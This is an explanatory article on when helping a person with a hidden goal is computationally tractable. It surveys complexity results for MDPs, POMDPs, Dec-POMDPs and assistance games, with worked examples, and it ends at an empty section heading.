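# When is it computationally tractable to help a person whose goals are hidden?

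## What is the problem of helping with a hidden goal, and what counts as tractable?

Helping with a hidden goal is a planning problem in which a human and an assistant act in the same world and share one score. The score depends on the human's goal, which only the human knows, so the assistant has to learn it from the human's behaviour while doing its share of the work. Computing the pair's best behaviour can be trivial, or so hard that no efficient general method can exist. The difficulty depends heavily on seemingly minor details, such as whether the human plans around the assistant and whether anything besides the goal is hidden.

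*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example set in a kitchen. A human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato). At every step, the human and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The assistant sees what is on the counter and what the human does, but not which dish the human has chosen. The human cannot announce the choice, which represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

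### From one decision-maker to two

In an easier version of the kitchen problem, the order hangs on the wall and the human follows a fixed routine. Only the assistant has decisions to make, and it can see everything that matters. This is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, one decision-maker sees the full state of the world and picks an action, and the world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. An MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, b₀, H⟩. S is the set of states (here, the dish ordered and the units of each ingredient on the counter), and A is the set of actions (bread, meat, tomato, nothing). T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. b₀ is the distribution over starting states, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which reward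 counts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose the order is no longer on the wall. The human still follows the same routine, which depends on the dish and the counter, but the dish is now a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. The problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀, H⟩, which adds a set Ω of possible observations and a table O(o | s, a, s′) with the probability of each observation o. In the kitchen, the informative observation is whatever the human has just prepared.

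An assistant in this position can keep a belief, a probability distribution over what is hidden, and revise it by Bayes' rule after every observation. In general form the new belief is b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ O(o | s, a, s′) T(s′ | s, a) b(s), where ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1. With two dishes the arithmetic is short. Suppose the assistant starts at 0.5 for each dish. Suppose also that a human who wants a sandwich picks bread with probability 0.6, meat with 0.3 and tomato, by mistake, with 0.1, while a human who wants soup picks bread with 0.2, meat with 0.2 and tomato with 0.6. The human picks bread. Then

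b′(sandwich) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

If the same probabilities hold at the second step and the human picks a tomato, the belief that the goal is a sandwich falls to (0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25), or one third. The tomato outweighs the bread because a soup-maker is six times as likely as a sandwich-maker to pick a tomato, while a sandwich-maker is only three times as likely as a soup-maker to pick bread.

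The assistant only needs to carry its belief forward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents the classical theorem that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and that an optimal policy for this MDP yields an optimal policy for the POMDP. The drawback is that the MDP has a continuum of states, even though the kitchen had only finitely many.

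So far, we have assumed that the human follows a fixed routine. But a human who knows that the assistant is watching might reach for a tomato first because it is the clearest sign of soup. The 0.6 and the 0.2 in the calculation above are then no longer fixed by the environment, because they depend on the human's policy. That policy depends on how the assistant will respond, which depends on how the assistant interprets the human's actions. With two planners, the model becomes a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, written as ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, b₀, H⟩. The human is partner 1 and the assistant is partner 2. Each has their own actions and observations, and T, R and O now depend on both partners' actions, but there is still only one reward function. A solution is a pair of policies, each mapping one partner's own history of observations to an action. The policies are chosen together before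 the work begins but carried out separately. The kitchen is an assistance game, a special Dec-POMDP in which the goal is the only thing that one partner knows and the other does not.

### How hard is each model?

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the computation needed to solve it grows with the length of the written input, which here means the tables T, R and O. They prefer yes-or-no questions, so the planning task becomes deciding whether there is a policy whose expected reward is at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

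P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as a number of steps proportional to the square or cube of the input length. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. For example, a completed Sudoku is quick to check but may be slow to produce. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such an algorithm may run for exponential time because it can reuse its memory. EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. NEXP is defined like NP but with exponential limits, so a proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Each class contains the one before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP.

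A problem is hard for a class if, for every problem in the class, an efficient translation turns each instance into an instance of the hard problem with the same yes or no answer. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it. Complete problems are the most difficult in their class, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

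Planning in each of the three models is complete for a different complexity class. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning is P-complete in an MDP and PSPACE-complete in the partially observed version. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues then showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two partners, by encoding a tiling puzzle in the partners' task.

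It is easier to see why each problem belongs to its complexity class than why it is hard for that class. In an MDP with a finite horizon, a planner can compute the value of every state at the last step and then work backwards one step at a time, which takes roughly H × |S|² × |A| operations. In a POMDP, it can explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each branch. This doesn't work in the decentralized problem, because the assistant has to act identically in all situations that look alike to it, including situations that the human can tell apart. The planner therefore can't choose actions on one branch independently of the others. It has to consider whole policies, which are exponentially long when written out.

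The results placing POMDPs in PSPACE and Dec-POMDPs in NEXP assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. The hardness results hold with or without that limit, and Bernstein and colleagues left open the exact complexity class for arbitrary horizons. If the horizon is infinite, exact planning in a POMDP is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide every case. The same is true for Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs as a special case.

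Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. The case against a polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs is weaker, because nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE are different classes. Nobody has proved that EXP differs from NEXP either. If they do differ, as complexity theorists believe, then Dec-POMDPs need more than exponential time in the worst case, as Bernstein and colleagues note.

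These gaps remain despite a remarkable year for mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not separate the ordinary classes. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They disagree about how close a proof is. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, while Scott Aaronson, another theorist, whom Basu and Sabin quote, thinks one is not far off.

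### What can grow

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of its input can still be too slow if the input is large, and several parts of an assistance problem can make it large.

The number of possible states grows quickly as the world gains more parts. A counter that holds zero to four units of each of three ingredients has 5³ = 125 possible states. With ten ingredients, it has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

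The number of actions a planner must consider grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. A human who plans needs a rule that assigns an action to each dish they might have wanted, because the assistant will interpret the action it sees against those alternatives. With four actions and two dishes, there are 4² = 16 such rules for a single step, and with ten dishes there are 4¹⁰, just over a million. The standard way of turning an assistance game into a POMDP treats each rule, paired with an assistant action, as one action of an imagined single planner. Malik and colleagues give the number of these combined actions as |A₁|^|Θ| × |A₂|, where A₁ is the set of human actions, A₂ is the set of assistant actions, and Θ is the set of possible goals. Because only the number of human actions is raised to the power |Θ|, giving the human more actions adds far more computation than giving the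 assistant more.

The problem also grows quickly with the horizon, the number of steps to plan for. Garrido-Merchán counts histories for a lone decision-maker with just two actions and two observations: 64 of length three, and more than a million of length ten. A deterministic policy must choose an action for each history that can precede a step, so there are about two million policies for three steps. For ten steps, the number of policies has more than 105,000 digits. Searching through policies one by one is therefore infeasible, so all the useful methods avoid telling most histories apart.

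### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A completeness theorem concerns the hardest instances of each size and doesn't show how common they are. The kitchen is an easy instance. If the partners have two steps, the assistant can prepare bread and then meat, whatever the dish. A human who wants a sandwich adds one more unit of bread and then rests, while a human who wants soup adds two tomatoes. They make the right dish every time, and the assistant never needs to know which one it is.

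The assistant can help in this example because the recipes share ingredients. If the two dishes instead had no ingredient in common and took four units each, and both partners had to contribute something useful at both steps, the assistant's first move would be a blind guess. With equal odds on the two dishes, no pair of policies could succeed more than half the time, but planning would still be computationally easy. A hidden goal makes planning computationally hard only when there are many private situations whose best responses constrain one another, so that the planner cannot choose any of them separately. The tiling construction of Bernstein and colleagues encodes exponentially many such constraints in a small description, but a real kitchen may have very few.

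Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the instances people care about, and that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow to run. But to claim that typical cases are easy, one must specify which cases are typical. For assistance problems, it has been more productive to name a property, such as the human following a fixed routine, and prove that every problem with that property is easier.

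### Four senses of "tractable"

Results about assistance problems use the word in at least four ways, and a method can succeed in one sense while failing in another.

The strictest standard of tractability is exact solution in polynomial time, which means that an algorithm returns an optimal policy for every instance in time polynomial in the size of the input. Whether an algorithm meets this standard depends on how the input size is measured. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of the human's one-step rules is exponential in the number of goals, so it can accurately be described either way.

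A guaranteed approximation loses at most a known amount of reward, ε. If ε is 0.05 in the kitchen, the pair may spoil at most five more meals in a hundred than the best possible pair would. Such a guarantee can exist even when solving the problem exactly is impossible. For example, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that gets within ε of the optimum for infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs in finite time and memory. But a finite time can still be too long to be practical, so an approximation counts as tractable only if its time bound is also reasonable.

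Another standard is bounded regret, which limits the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, often an assistant that knew the goal from the start. In the kitchen whose dishes share no ingredients, the best pair has a regret of 0.5 on a single meal, and more computation can't lower it because the assistant lacks information. If the same human wants the same dish on a hundred evenings, however, the assistant can find out on the first evening and get the other ninety-nine right. The total expected regret over the hundred meals is still 0.5. Low regret therefore doesn't require an optimal policy, and an optimal policy may have high regret, so a regret bound means little unless its benchmark is stated.

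The loosest sense of "tractable" is good performance in practice. Malik and colleagues found that their planning method made exact solution several orders of magnitude faster, and that approximate solvers using it earned substantially more reward. Part of this improvement is proven, since the method removes the factor |A₁|^|Θ| from each round of planning. But the planner is still a POMDP solver with the same worst case as others, and the measured gains are evidence only about the problems they tested and similar ones.

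## How hard is planning when each partner has private information?

A lone decision-maker with incomplete information can summarize its observations as a belief about the state of the world and choose its actions from that. For partners with private information, such a belief isn't enough, which is the main reason a Dec-POMDP is harder than a POMDP. The assistant's best action depends on what the human is about to do, which depends on what the human has seen. An assistant may know exactly what is on the stove and still not know whether to lift its side of a heavy pot, because it can't tell whether the human has heard the timer.

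The planner chooses both partners' plans at once. If the human's plan were fixed and known, the assistant could keep a joint belief about the state and the human's observations, and would face an ordinary (though large) POMDP. But until the planner has chosen the human's plan, no rule connects the human's observations to the human's actions, so the assistant can't predict those actions. Each partner's plan therefore has to give an action for every possible history of that partner's own observations.

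### Counting the plans

Suppose each partner chooses between two actions at each of three steps and receives one of two observations between steps. A partner can have one history at the first step (the empty one), two at the second and four at the third, which makes seven. A plan assigns one of two actions to each history, so each partner has 2⁷ = 128 plans, and the pair has 128² = 16,384 joint plans. With four steps the pair has about a billion, and with five steps more than four billion billion. (Histories could also include the partner's own past actions, but anyone who follows a fixed plan can work those out from the observations.)

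The number of plans does not make the problem hard. A single planner who saw both partners' observations and chose both actions would have even more plans. With four joint actions at each of 21 histories, there would be 4^21, or about 4.4 trillion, plans for three steps. But this planner needs to make only 21 small choices, because it can pick the best joint action separately for each of the 16 histories at the last step and then work backwards.

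Separated partners can't plan this way. At the last step, the same 16 combinations of histories arise, but the two plans have only eight entries in total, four for each partner. Each of the assistant's entries has to work with all four histories the human might have, and changing an entry to suit one of them may worsen the result for the other three.

### The tiling proof

This conflict is the source of Bernstein and colleagues' NEXP-completeness result, which holds for any fixed number of two or more partners. Their proof translates a tiling puzzle into a task for two partners.

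The puzzle gives a board of n × n cells, a list of tile types, a list H of the pairs of types that may stand side by side, and a list V of the pairs that may stand one above the other. The top-left cell must hold type 0. The question is whether the board can be filled without breaking a rule. The puzzle is NEXP-complete because n is written in binary. About twenty binary digits can specify a board with a million cells on each side, or a trillion cells in all.

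The Bernstein and colleagues conference version from 2000 has the simpler construction, which works like questioning two witnesses in separate rooms:

1. Coin flips pick two cells of the board, one binary digit at a time. Each partner sees the digits of only one cell. This takes 4 log₂ n steps, or 80 for the million-sided board.
2. Each partner names a tile type for their own cell without knowing the other's cell.
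3. The pair receives 0 if the answers break no rule and −1 otherwise. If the cells are the same, the types must match. If the cells are neighbours, the types must be a pair in H or V. If partner 1 has the top-left cell, partner 1 must name type 0. For other pairs of cells, any answer passes.
4. The planning question is whether some joint plan has an expected reward of at least 0.

If a valid tiling exists, the partners can agree on it beforehand, answer from it and always receive 0. Conversely, if a joint plan has an expected reward of 0, it can never lead to −1, whichever cells the coins pick, because no reward is positive. For each cell, both partners must then give the same type, so they are answering from a single tiling, which must satisfy H and V everywhere. Deciding whether the partners can reach an expected reward of 0 therefore also decides whether a valid tiling exists.

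The translation is efficient only if the task has a short description, so the state tracks a few running facts rather than storing the two cells. These include how many digits the coins have produced and whether the cells are so far equal or adjacent. Checking adjacency takes little memory because the two numbers can be compared digit by digit from the right. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the run of 1s at its right end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The number of states grows only as a power of log n, while the partners' plan must cover n² cells.

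A single planner that saw both cells would have a much easier task, because it could choose two types that suited that pair and would not need a tiling of the whole board.

### Two partners who together see everything

In the conference construction, neither partner sees whether the two cells are adjacent. The proof therefore leaves open whether planning is easier in a Dec-MDP, a Dec-POMDP in which the partners' combined observations always reveal the full state. This case matters for assistance because a human who sees the kitchen and knows the goal already knows the full state.

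The conference version proves that Dec-MDPs with three or more partners are NEXP-complete, by adding a partner who sees everything but has only one action. For two partners, the same construction shows only that the problem is PSPACE-hard. It turns a POMDP into a crude assistance problem, in which the fully informed partner has no choice of action and the other must act on partial information.

The journal version from 2002 settles the two-partner case: it is also NEXP-complete. The difficulty was that partners who knew how their cells were related could tailor their answers to that relation. Bernstein and colleagues therefore arranged for the relation to emerge only after the partners had answered, in five phases:

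- **Select:** chance fixes one digit of each partner's cell and shows it to the other partner.
- **Generate:** chance fills in the remaining digits, and each partner sees their own cell.
- **Query:** each partner names a tile type.
- **Echo:** each partner repeats the digits of their cell, and the state tracks how the repeated cells are related. Repeating the selected digit wrongly costs 1.
- **Test:** the pair loses 1 if the two types break a rule for cells related in that way.

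The risk of a penalty keeps partners from lying in the echo phase to make their cells seem unrelated, which would let any answer pass. Neither partner knows which of their own digits was selected at random. On the million-sided board a cell has 40 digits, so changing one incurs the penalty with probability 1/40. Even that risk rules out lying, because the pair needs an expected reward of exactly 0.

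A partner who is shown a selected digit different from their own knows that the two cells are different. The proof therefore derives the tiling only from answers given when the digits agree. Neighbouring cells always have at least one digit in common, so these answers are still enough to test every rule.

Joint observability alone therefore doesn't make planning easier. However, the proof needs both partners to have private cells, and an assistant that lacks only the human's goal has no private information. The theorem thus doesn't establish that assistance games are as hard as the general model.

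Even approximating the optimal plan for a Dec-MDP is still as hard as NEXP, according to a result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) cite in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*.

### Partners in separate worlds

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for properties that make the problem easier. Their running example has two rovers that must meet on a grid without being able to see each other. The state splits into s₁, the position of rover 1, and s₂, the position of rover 2. The problem has independent transitions if each partner's part of the state changes only through that partner's own actions:

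P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

It has independent observations if what each partner sees depends only on their own part and their own action:

O(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₁′, s₂′) = O₁(o₁ | s₁, a₁, s₁′) × O₂(o₂ | s₂, a₂, s₂′).

Two rovers don't have independent transitions if they can push the same boulder, and they don't have independent observations if one rover's flashlight affects what the other can see.

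Planning is NP-complete in a Dec-MDP with both kinds of independence. The partners' observations together reveal the whole state, and neither observation carries information about the other partner's part, so each partner must see their own part with certainty. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each partner then needs to know only the current state of their own part and the time. With two local states and ten steps, a partner's plan has at most 20 entries, compared with 1,023 for a plan that covers every history. Plans this short can be written down and checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

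The problem is still NP-hard because the partners share a reward, so the best place for one rover to go depends on where the other is going. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* gives an exact algorithm for partners connected only through the reward. If the observations don't jointly reveal the state, independence may help less. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether that case is any easier than NEXP.

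These conditions exclude most of what an assistant does. The hidden goal belongs to the human's part of the state, so with independent observations, nothing the assistant sees depends on the goal or on the human's actions, and its belief about the goal never changes. With independent transitions, the assistant also can't change the human's part of the state, for example by fetching a tool or clearing a path.

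The partners can still divide the work, but the assistant has to do the same thing whatever the human wants. The earlier kitchen plan, in which the assistant prepares bread and meat for either dish, would work even if the partners stood at separate counters.

The assumption suits robots that work side by side. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) applies it to robots that monitor an area as they move through it. Each robot's movement depends only on its own actions, but its rewards for coverage and penalties for collisions also depend on the other robots.

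### Known destinations

Goldman and Zilberstein also studied goal-oriented problems, in which the partners try to reach a particular state, such as both rovers being at the lander. Such a state is called a target here to distinguish it from the human's hidden goal. At least one target must be reachable, every action has a cost, and the pair earns a bonus only if it is in a target state when time runs out. Planning is still NEXP-complete with this structure alone, because the partners in the tiling task can be given a target that they reach only by answering consistently.

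Planning becomes P-complete if the problem is a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, there is a single target, and all actions have the same cost, except that a partner who has reached their half of the target can wait at no cost. The Opt1Goal algorithm solves one MDP per partner to find the lowest-cost way for that partner to reach their half.

The argument for this algorithm assumes that the route with the lowest expected penalty is also the best one, which may not hold if a partner can get stuck. Suppose a rover has ten steps and receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the target. A shortcut reaches the target in one step half the time and otherwise traps the rover until time runs out, so its expected penalty is 5.5. A safe road always takes six steps, for a penalty of 6. If the other rover is certain to arrive, the safe road is better whenever the bonus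 is more than 1. Otherwise, the choice also depends on how likely the other rover is to arrive, so the two MDPs are no longer separate. The algorithm does work on a grid where every move has the same chance of failing and a failed move leaves the rover in place, because the shortest route then has the lowest expected penalty and is also the most reliable.

Goldman and Zilberstein's result for several targets requires one more condition, "no benefit to change local goals". Suppose the partners set out for the target with the highest joint value. From every position a partner might reach on the way, continuing must be at least as good as heading for another target while the other partner keeps to the original plan. The condition could fail when a rover slips and ends up beside a different meeting point, if only because stopping there would avoid the penalties for further moves. When the condition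 holds, planning is again P-complete. The algorithm, OptNGoals, runs Opt1Goal for each target and keeps the best result.

Both algorithms assume that the partners know which targets are worth reaching, but an assistant doesn't know this when the person's goal is hidden. OptNGoals also commits the pair to one target before either partner moves. In the kitchen, the assistant would have to guess the dish before seeing what the human does.

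### A little interaction is enough

Real helpers affect the people they help. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein examined how much agents can interact before the easier classes of problem become hard. The problem splits into separate MDPs and is easy when transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, but it is NEXP-complete when only the rewards are.

They also studied two models in which the partners interact very little. In both, each partner sees their own part of the state with certainty, and the total reward is the sum of the partners' separate rewards. In the event-driven model, something one partner does can change the outcome of a particular action by the other, as when one must finish a subtask before the other can continue. In the state-dependent model, the partners affect only which actions are available to each other. For example, if two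 people share a rowboat but otherwise ignore each other, whoever crosses the stream first leaves the other without it.

Planning is NEXP-complete in both models. The proofs adapt the tiling task by recording each partner's answer in the other partner's part of the state, so the rewards can stay separate. Planning in the event-driven model is in NP if the number of dependencies grows only logarithmically with the number of states, to roughly ten for a thousand states or twenty for a million.

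These links are ordinary ways of helping or getting in the way, such as unlocking a door, chopping what the other person will cook, or taking the only sharp knife. An assistance problem can therefore be tractable because it has few links, but not merely because each one is simple. These are worst-case results, and Allen and Zilberstein note that specialised methods solve many instances of both models in reasonable time.

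### What communication changes

If private information makes planning hard, partners could try to remove it by talking. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, worked out when this helps. In their model, each partner observes, sends a message and then acts. Messages arrive at once and without errors, and both partners know this. Planning is complete for the class shown in each case:

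| What the partners observe | No messages | Messages that may have a cost | Free messages that can carry a full observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Together they see the full state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even together they see only clues | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Neither sees anything | NP | NP | NP |

When partners can send messages without penalty, they lose nothing by reporting every observation, because each can ignore what the other reports. Both then have the same history, and a single planner can choose their actions jointly. The problem becomes an MDP if the combined observations reveal the state and a POMDP if they don't.

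Goldman and Zilberstein, by contrast, conclude that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged. The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of problems. Goldman and Zilberstein let each problem set its own penalty for sending a message, so their class includes problems where the penalty outweighs the benefit of communicating. Those problems are as hard as if the partners couldn't communicate. They too note that planning is P-complete if communication carries no penalty and reveals the full state. Pynadath and Tambe add that planning also becomes easier when messages carry a penalty, as long as reporting everything is still the best policy.

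Taking away both partners' observations reduces the complexity of planning from NEXP to NP, as the last row of the table shows, but Pynadath and Tambe point out that the pair should then expect a lower reward.

When sending a message carries a moderate penalty, the partners must also plan when to speak. STEAM, a teamwork system that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, sends a message if the probability of a coordination failure times the penalty for that failure exceeds the penalty for the message. Suppose an assistant has a 20% chance of making the wrong dish, and the penalty is 10 for a ruined meal and 1 for a question. The expected penalty for not asking is 2, so by this rule it should ask. This calculation ignores how the answer might affect later steps. Pynadath and Tambe show how to calculate exactly whether a single announcement that the task is finished is worth sending at a given moment,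 but the computation time grows exponentially with the horizon.

If communication in an assistance game were free and complete, the human would tell the assistant the goal. Planning would then be an MDP, provided the assistant could see everything else. The kitchen example rules out such communication by assumption, and in practice the message would have to convey the whole reward function. Saying "soup" is easy, but it leaves out how salty the soup should be and whether a quick meal matters more than a good one.

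The human's actions can also carry information. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication and show that actions can replace messages in a Dec-MDP. Their construction alternates between turns for working and turns in which a partner acts only to reveal their observations to the other. A cook has no spare turns for this. Reaching for a tomato first may reveal that the goal is soup, but it also uses up a step of the cooking.

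## What do partners gain from the information they share?

Partners with private information usually also share a lot of information, such as what is on the counter or what each of them has just done. A planner can treat each possible state of this common information as a separate case and solve the cases one at a time. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) presents a general planning method based on this idea, called the common-information approach. How much the method helps depends mostly on how much information stays private.

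### Splitting one search into two

In the simplest example, two partners each act once and every variable has two possible values. Suppose both partners can see whether the oven is on. Only the human knows whether the guests have arrived, and only the assistant knows whether there is any milk. Each partner picks one of two actions, and the reward depends on both actions and the state of the kitchen.

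Each partner can face four situations (oven on or off, private fact true or false), so each partner has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for choosing an action. A planner that compares every pair of rules, one for each partner, has to evaluate 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

But both partners will know whether the oven is on, so the planner can consider that case by itself. With the oven on, each partner has two situations to tell apart and 2² = 4 possible rules, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. With the oven off there are another 16. The planner therefore needs only 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations. It loses nothing by working this way, because the expected reward is a sum of two terms, and each term depends on the rules for one case only:

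E[R] = P(on) × E[R | on, rules for on] + P(off) × E[R | off, rules for off].

The planner avoids more evaluations when the partners share more information. If the shared observation had ten possible values instead of two, there would be 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) pairs of rules, but the planner would need only 160 evaluations.

The private facts don't allow the same split, because each partner can see only their own.

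### The coordinator

When partners act repeatedly, their common information builds up. In Nayyar and colleagues' model, each partner has at every step a new observation, a local memory with some of their own past observations and actions, and a shared memory that both partners can read. After acting, each partner copies some of their own data into the shared memory, where it stays permanently, and updates their local memory. A protocol fixed in advance determines what they copy and what they keep locally.

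Let c be the contents of the shared memory, pᵢ be partner i's private information (the new observation and local memory), and z be the data that the partners add to the shared memory after acting. An ordinary policy for partner i is a rule gᵢ that turns pᵢ and c into an action.

A hypothetical coordinator can read the shared memory but none of the private information. It gives each partner a prescription γᵢ, a rule that assigns an action to each possible pᵢ. In the earlier example of two partners lifting a heavy pot, the human's prescription might be to lift if the timer has gone off and to keep stirring otherwise.

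*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) explains why the coordinator has to choose rules rather than actions. For one step-by-step calculation to produce both partners' policies, it must rest on a summary that both can compute, so it can use only their common information. But if the coordinator chose actions directly from that summary, the partners would be ignoring everything they privately know.

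### Why the coordinator faces a POMDP

The coordinator is a lone decision-maker with incomplete information. To show that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP, Nayyar and colleagues take the hidden state to be x = (s, p₁, p₂), which combines the state of the world with both partners' private information. The coordinator's action is the pair of prescriptions γ = (γ₁, γ₂), and the observation is z. The proof then checks each part of the definition:

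1. **Reward.** Partner i's action is γᵢ(pᵢ), so x and γ determine both actions, and with them the expected reward for the step.
2. **Transitions.** The next state of the world depends on s, the two actions and fresh random noise. The next observations depend on that new state and more fresh noise. Each new local memory is a fixed selection from the partner's old private information and latest action. The probabilities for the next x therefore depend only on the current x and γ.
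3. **Observations.** The newly shared data z is also a fixed selection from the partners' private information and actions, so x and γ determine it.

The second half of the proof shows that the partners don't need a real coordinator. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of ordinary policies, g₁ and g₂, by reading c and prescribing what they require for that c. Conversely, the partners can carry out any coordinator's strategy if each reads c, works out which prescriptions the coordinator would issue, and follows the one meant for them. If the strategy also depends on earlier prescriptions, the partners can reconstruct those, because the current shared memory contains all its earlier versions.

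The versions with and without a coordinator earn the same expected reward. For any fixed starting state and random noise, the first observations are the same in both, so the first actions are the same, and so are the next state and memories. The same reasoning applies to each later step up to the horizon. Since the rewards are equal for every outcome of the noise, an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives the partners an optimal pair of policies.

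### Planning with a common belief

By the standard theory of POMDPs, the coordinator can act optimally on a belief b about x, given the common information. The update has two stages. First, the coordinator rules out every x in which the prescriptions would have led the partners to share something other than z. Then the coordinator moves the remaining probabilities forward one step:

b′(x′) ∝ Σₓ P(x′ | x, γ) b(x), summing only over those x for which γ produces z.

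Suppose the common belief gives a probability of 0.3 that the human has heard the timer, and that the partners see each other's actions. If the prescription is to lift after hearing the timer and stir otherwise, a lift raises the probability to 1 and a stir lowers it to 0. If the prescription is to stir in either case, seeing the human stir leaves the probability at 0.3. How much an action reveals therefore depends on the prescription, so the coordinator has to weigh the information a prescription will reveal against the reward it will produce.

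The dynamic program does this weighing. It starts at the last step H and works backwards:

V_H(b) = max over γ of E[R | b, γ]

Vₜ(b) = max over γ of E[R + Vₜ₊₁(b′) | b, γ].

Each partner can then choose an optimal action using only their private information and b, so b can replace the whole shared history. Nayyar and colleagues also show that b can leave out the partners' newest observations, because the coordinator can work out the probabilities of those observations from the state of the world. Existing POMDP solvers can run the program.

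Mahajan and Mannan apply the method to two devices that share a communication channel. Each device can store one packet, and a new packet arrives at each with a fixed probability at every step. A device can send its packet successfully only if the other device doesn't try to send and the channel isn't busy with outside traffic. Each success adds 1 to the reward, and each attempt subtracts c. Each device observes whether it has a packet and what the other device did at the last step. If either of them tried to send, both also observe whether the channel was busy.

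An empty device has nothing to send, so a prescription only needs to specify whether a device with a packet should send it. The coordinator therefore chooses among four pairs of prescriptions. If packets arrive independently at the two devices, the common belief is determined by three probabilities: that the first device has a packet, that the second device has one, and that the channel is busy.

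Mahajan and Mannan solved the case in which packets arrive with probability 0.3 and a busy or idle channel stays that way from one step to the next with probability 0.75. For c = 0.3, the best plan after finding the channel busy is for both devices to stay silent for one step, then give the turn to whichever is more likely to have a packet. For c = 0.4, they should stay silent for two steps. Sending becomes worthwhile once the probability that the channel is idle exceeds c. That probability is 0.25 one step after the channel was busy, 0.375 after two steps and about 0.44 after three, so it first exceeds 0.3 at the second step and 0.4 at the third.

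For c = 0.5, the probability that the channel is idle never gets high enough to make an attempt worthwhile for its immediate reward alone. The optimal plan still has a device try again after three silent steps, because both devices learn about the channel from the attempt, and an idle channel will probably stay idle.

### Why it isn't enough to improve one partner at a time

An older method, the person-by-person approach, fixes one partner's policy and optimizes the other's, so each step is an ordinary POMDP. But it can't be used to show that the common belief adequately summarizes the shared history.

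Suppose the human follows a fixed policy of lifting the pot only if the assistant put bread on the counter at the first step. The assistant then has to remember the bread to predict the human, even if the bread is irrelevant to the pot and to anyone's private information. A common belief about the kitchen would leave it out. More generally, if one partner's policy uses the entire shared history, the other may need the entire history to respond well. The common belief is enough only when both partners ignore the rest of the history. Nayyar and colleagues could prove this because the coordinator chooses both partners' prescriptions at once.

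The person-by-person approach can also settle on a bad plan. Suppose two people carrying a table score 1 if both turn left, 100 if both turn right and 0 if they turn different ways. If both plan to turn left, neither can do better by changing alone, so a search that improves one person's policy at a time stops there. Mahajan and Mannan note that such a plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, as replacing 100 with ever larger numbers shows.

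They still recommend the approach as a first step. In the channel example, they used it to show that a device needs to track only whether it has a packet now, not its whole history of packets. With so little private information left, the coordinator's problem became small enough to solve.

*Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi, 2026) revives the person-by-person approach for partners who share their data after a delay. Each partner has a separate dynamic program, based on the common belief and on a private belief about the world and the other partner's private information. Each program chooses actions rather than prescriptions, so its individual steps are easier. Charalambous et al. object that a coordinator's program "fails" when the partners share nothing, because it has no data to condition on.

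That objection is too strong, because Nayyar and colleagues' program still gives an optimal plan when nothing is shared, although it no longer breaks the search into smaller cases. The newer method guarantees only that neither partner can do better by changing their own plan alone, which is also true of the couple who both turn left.

### The price of private information

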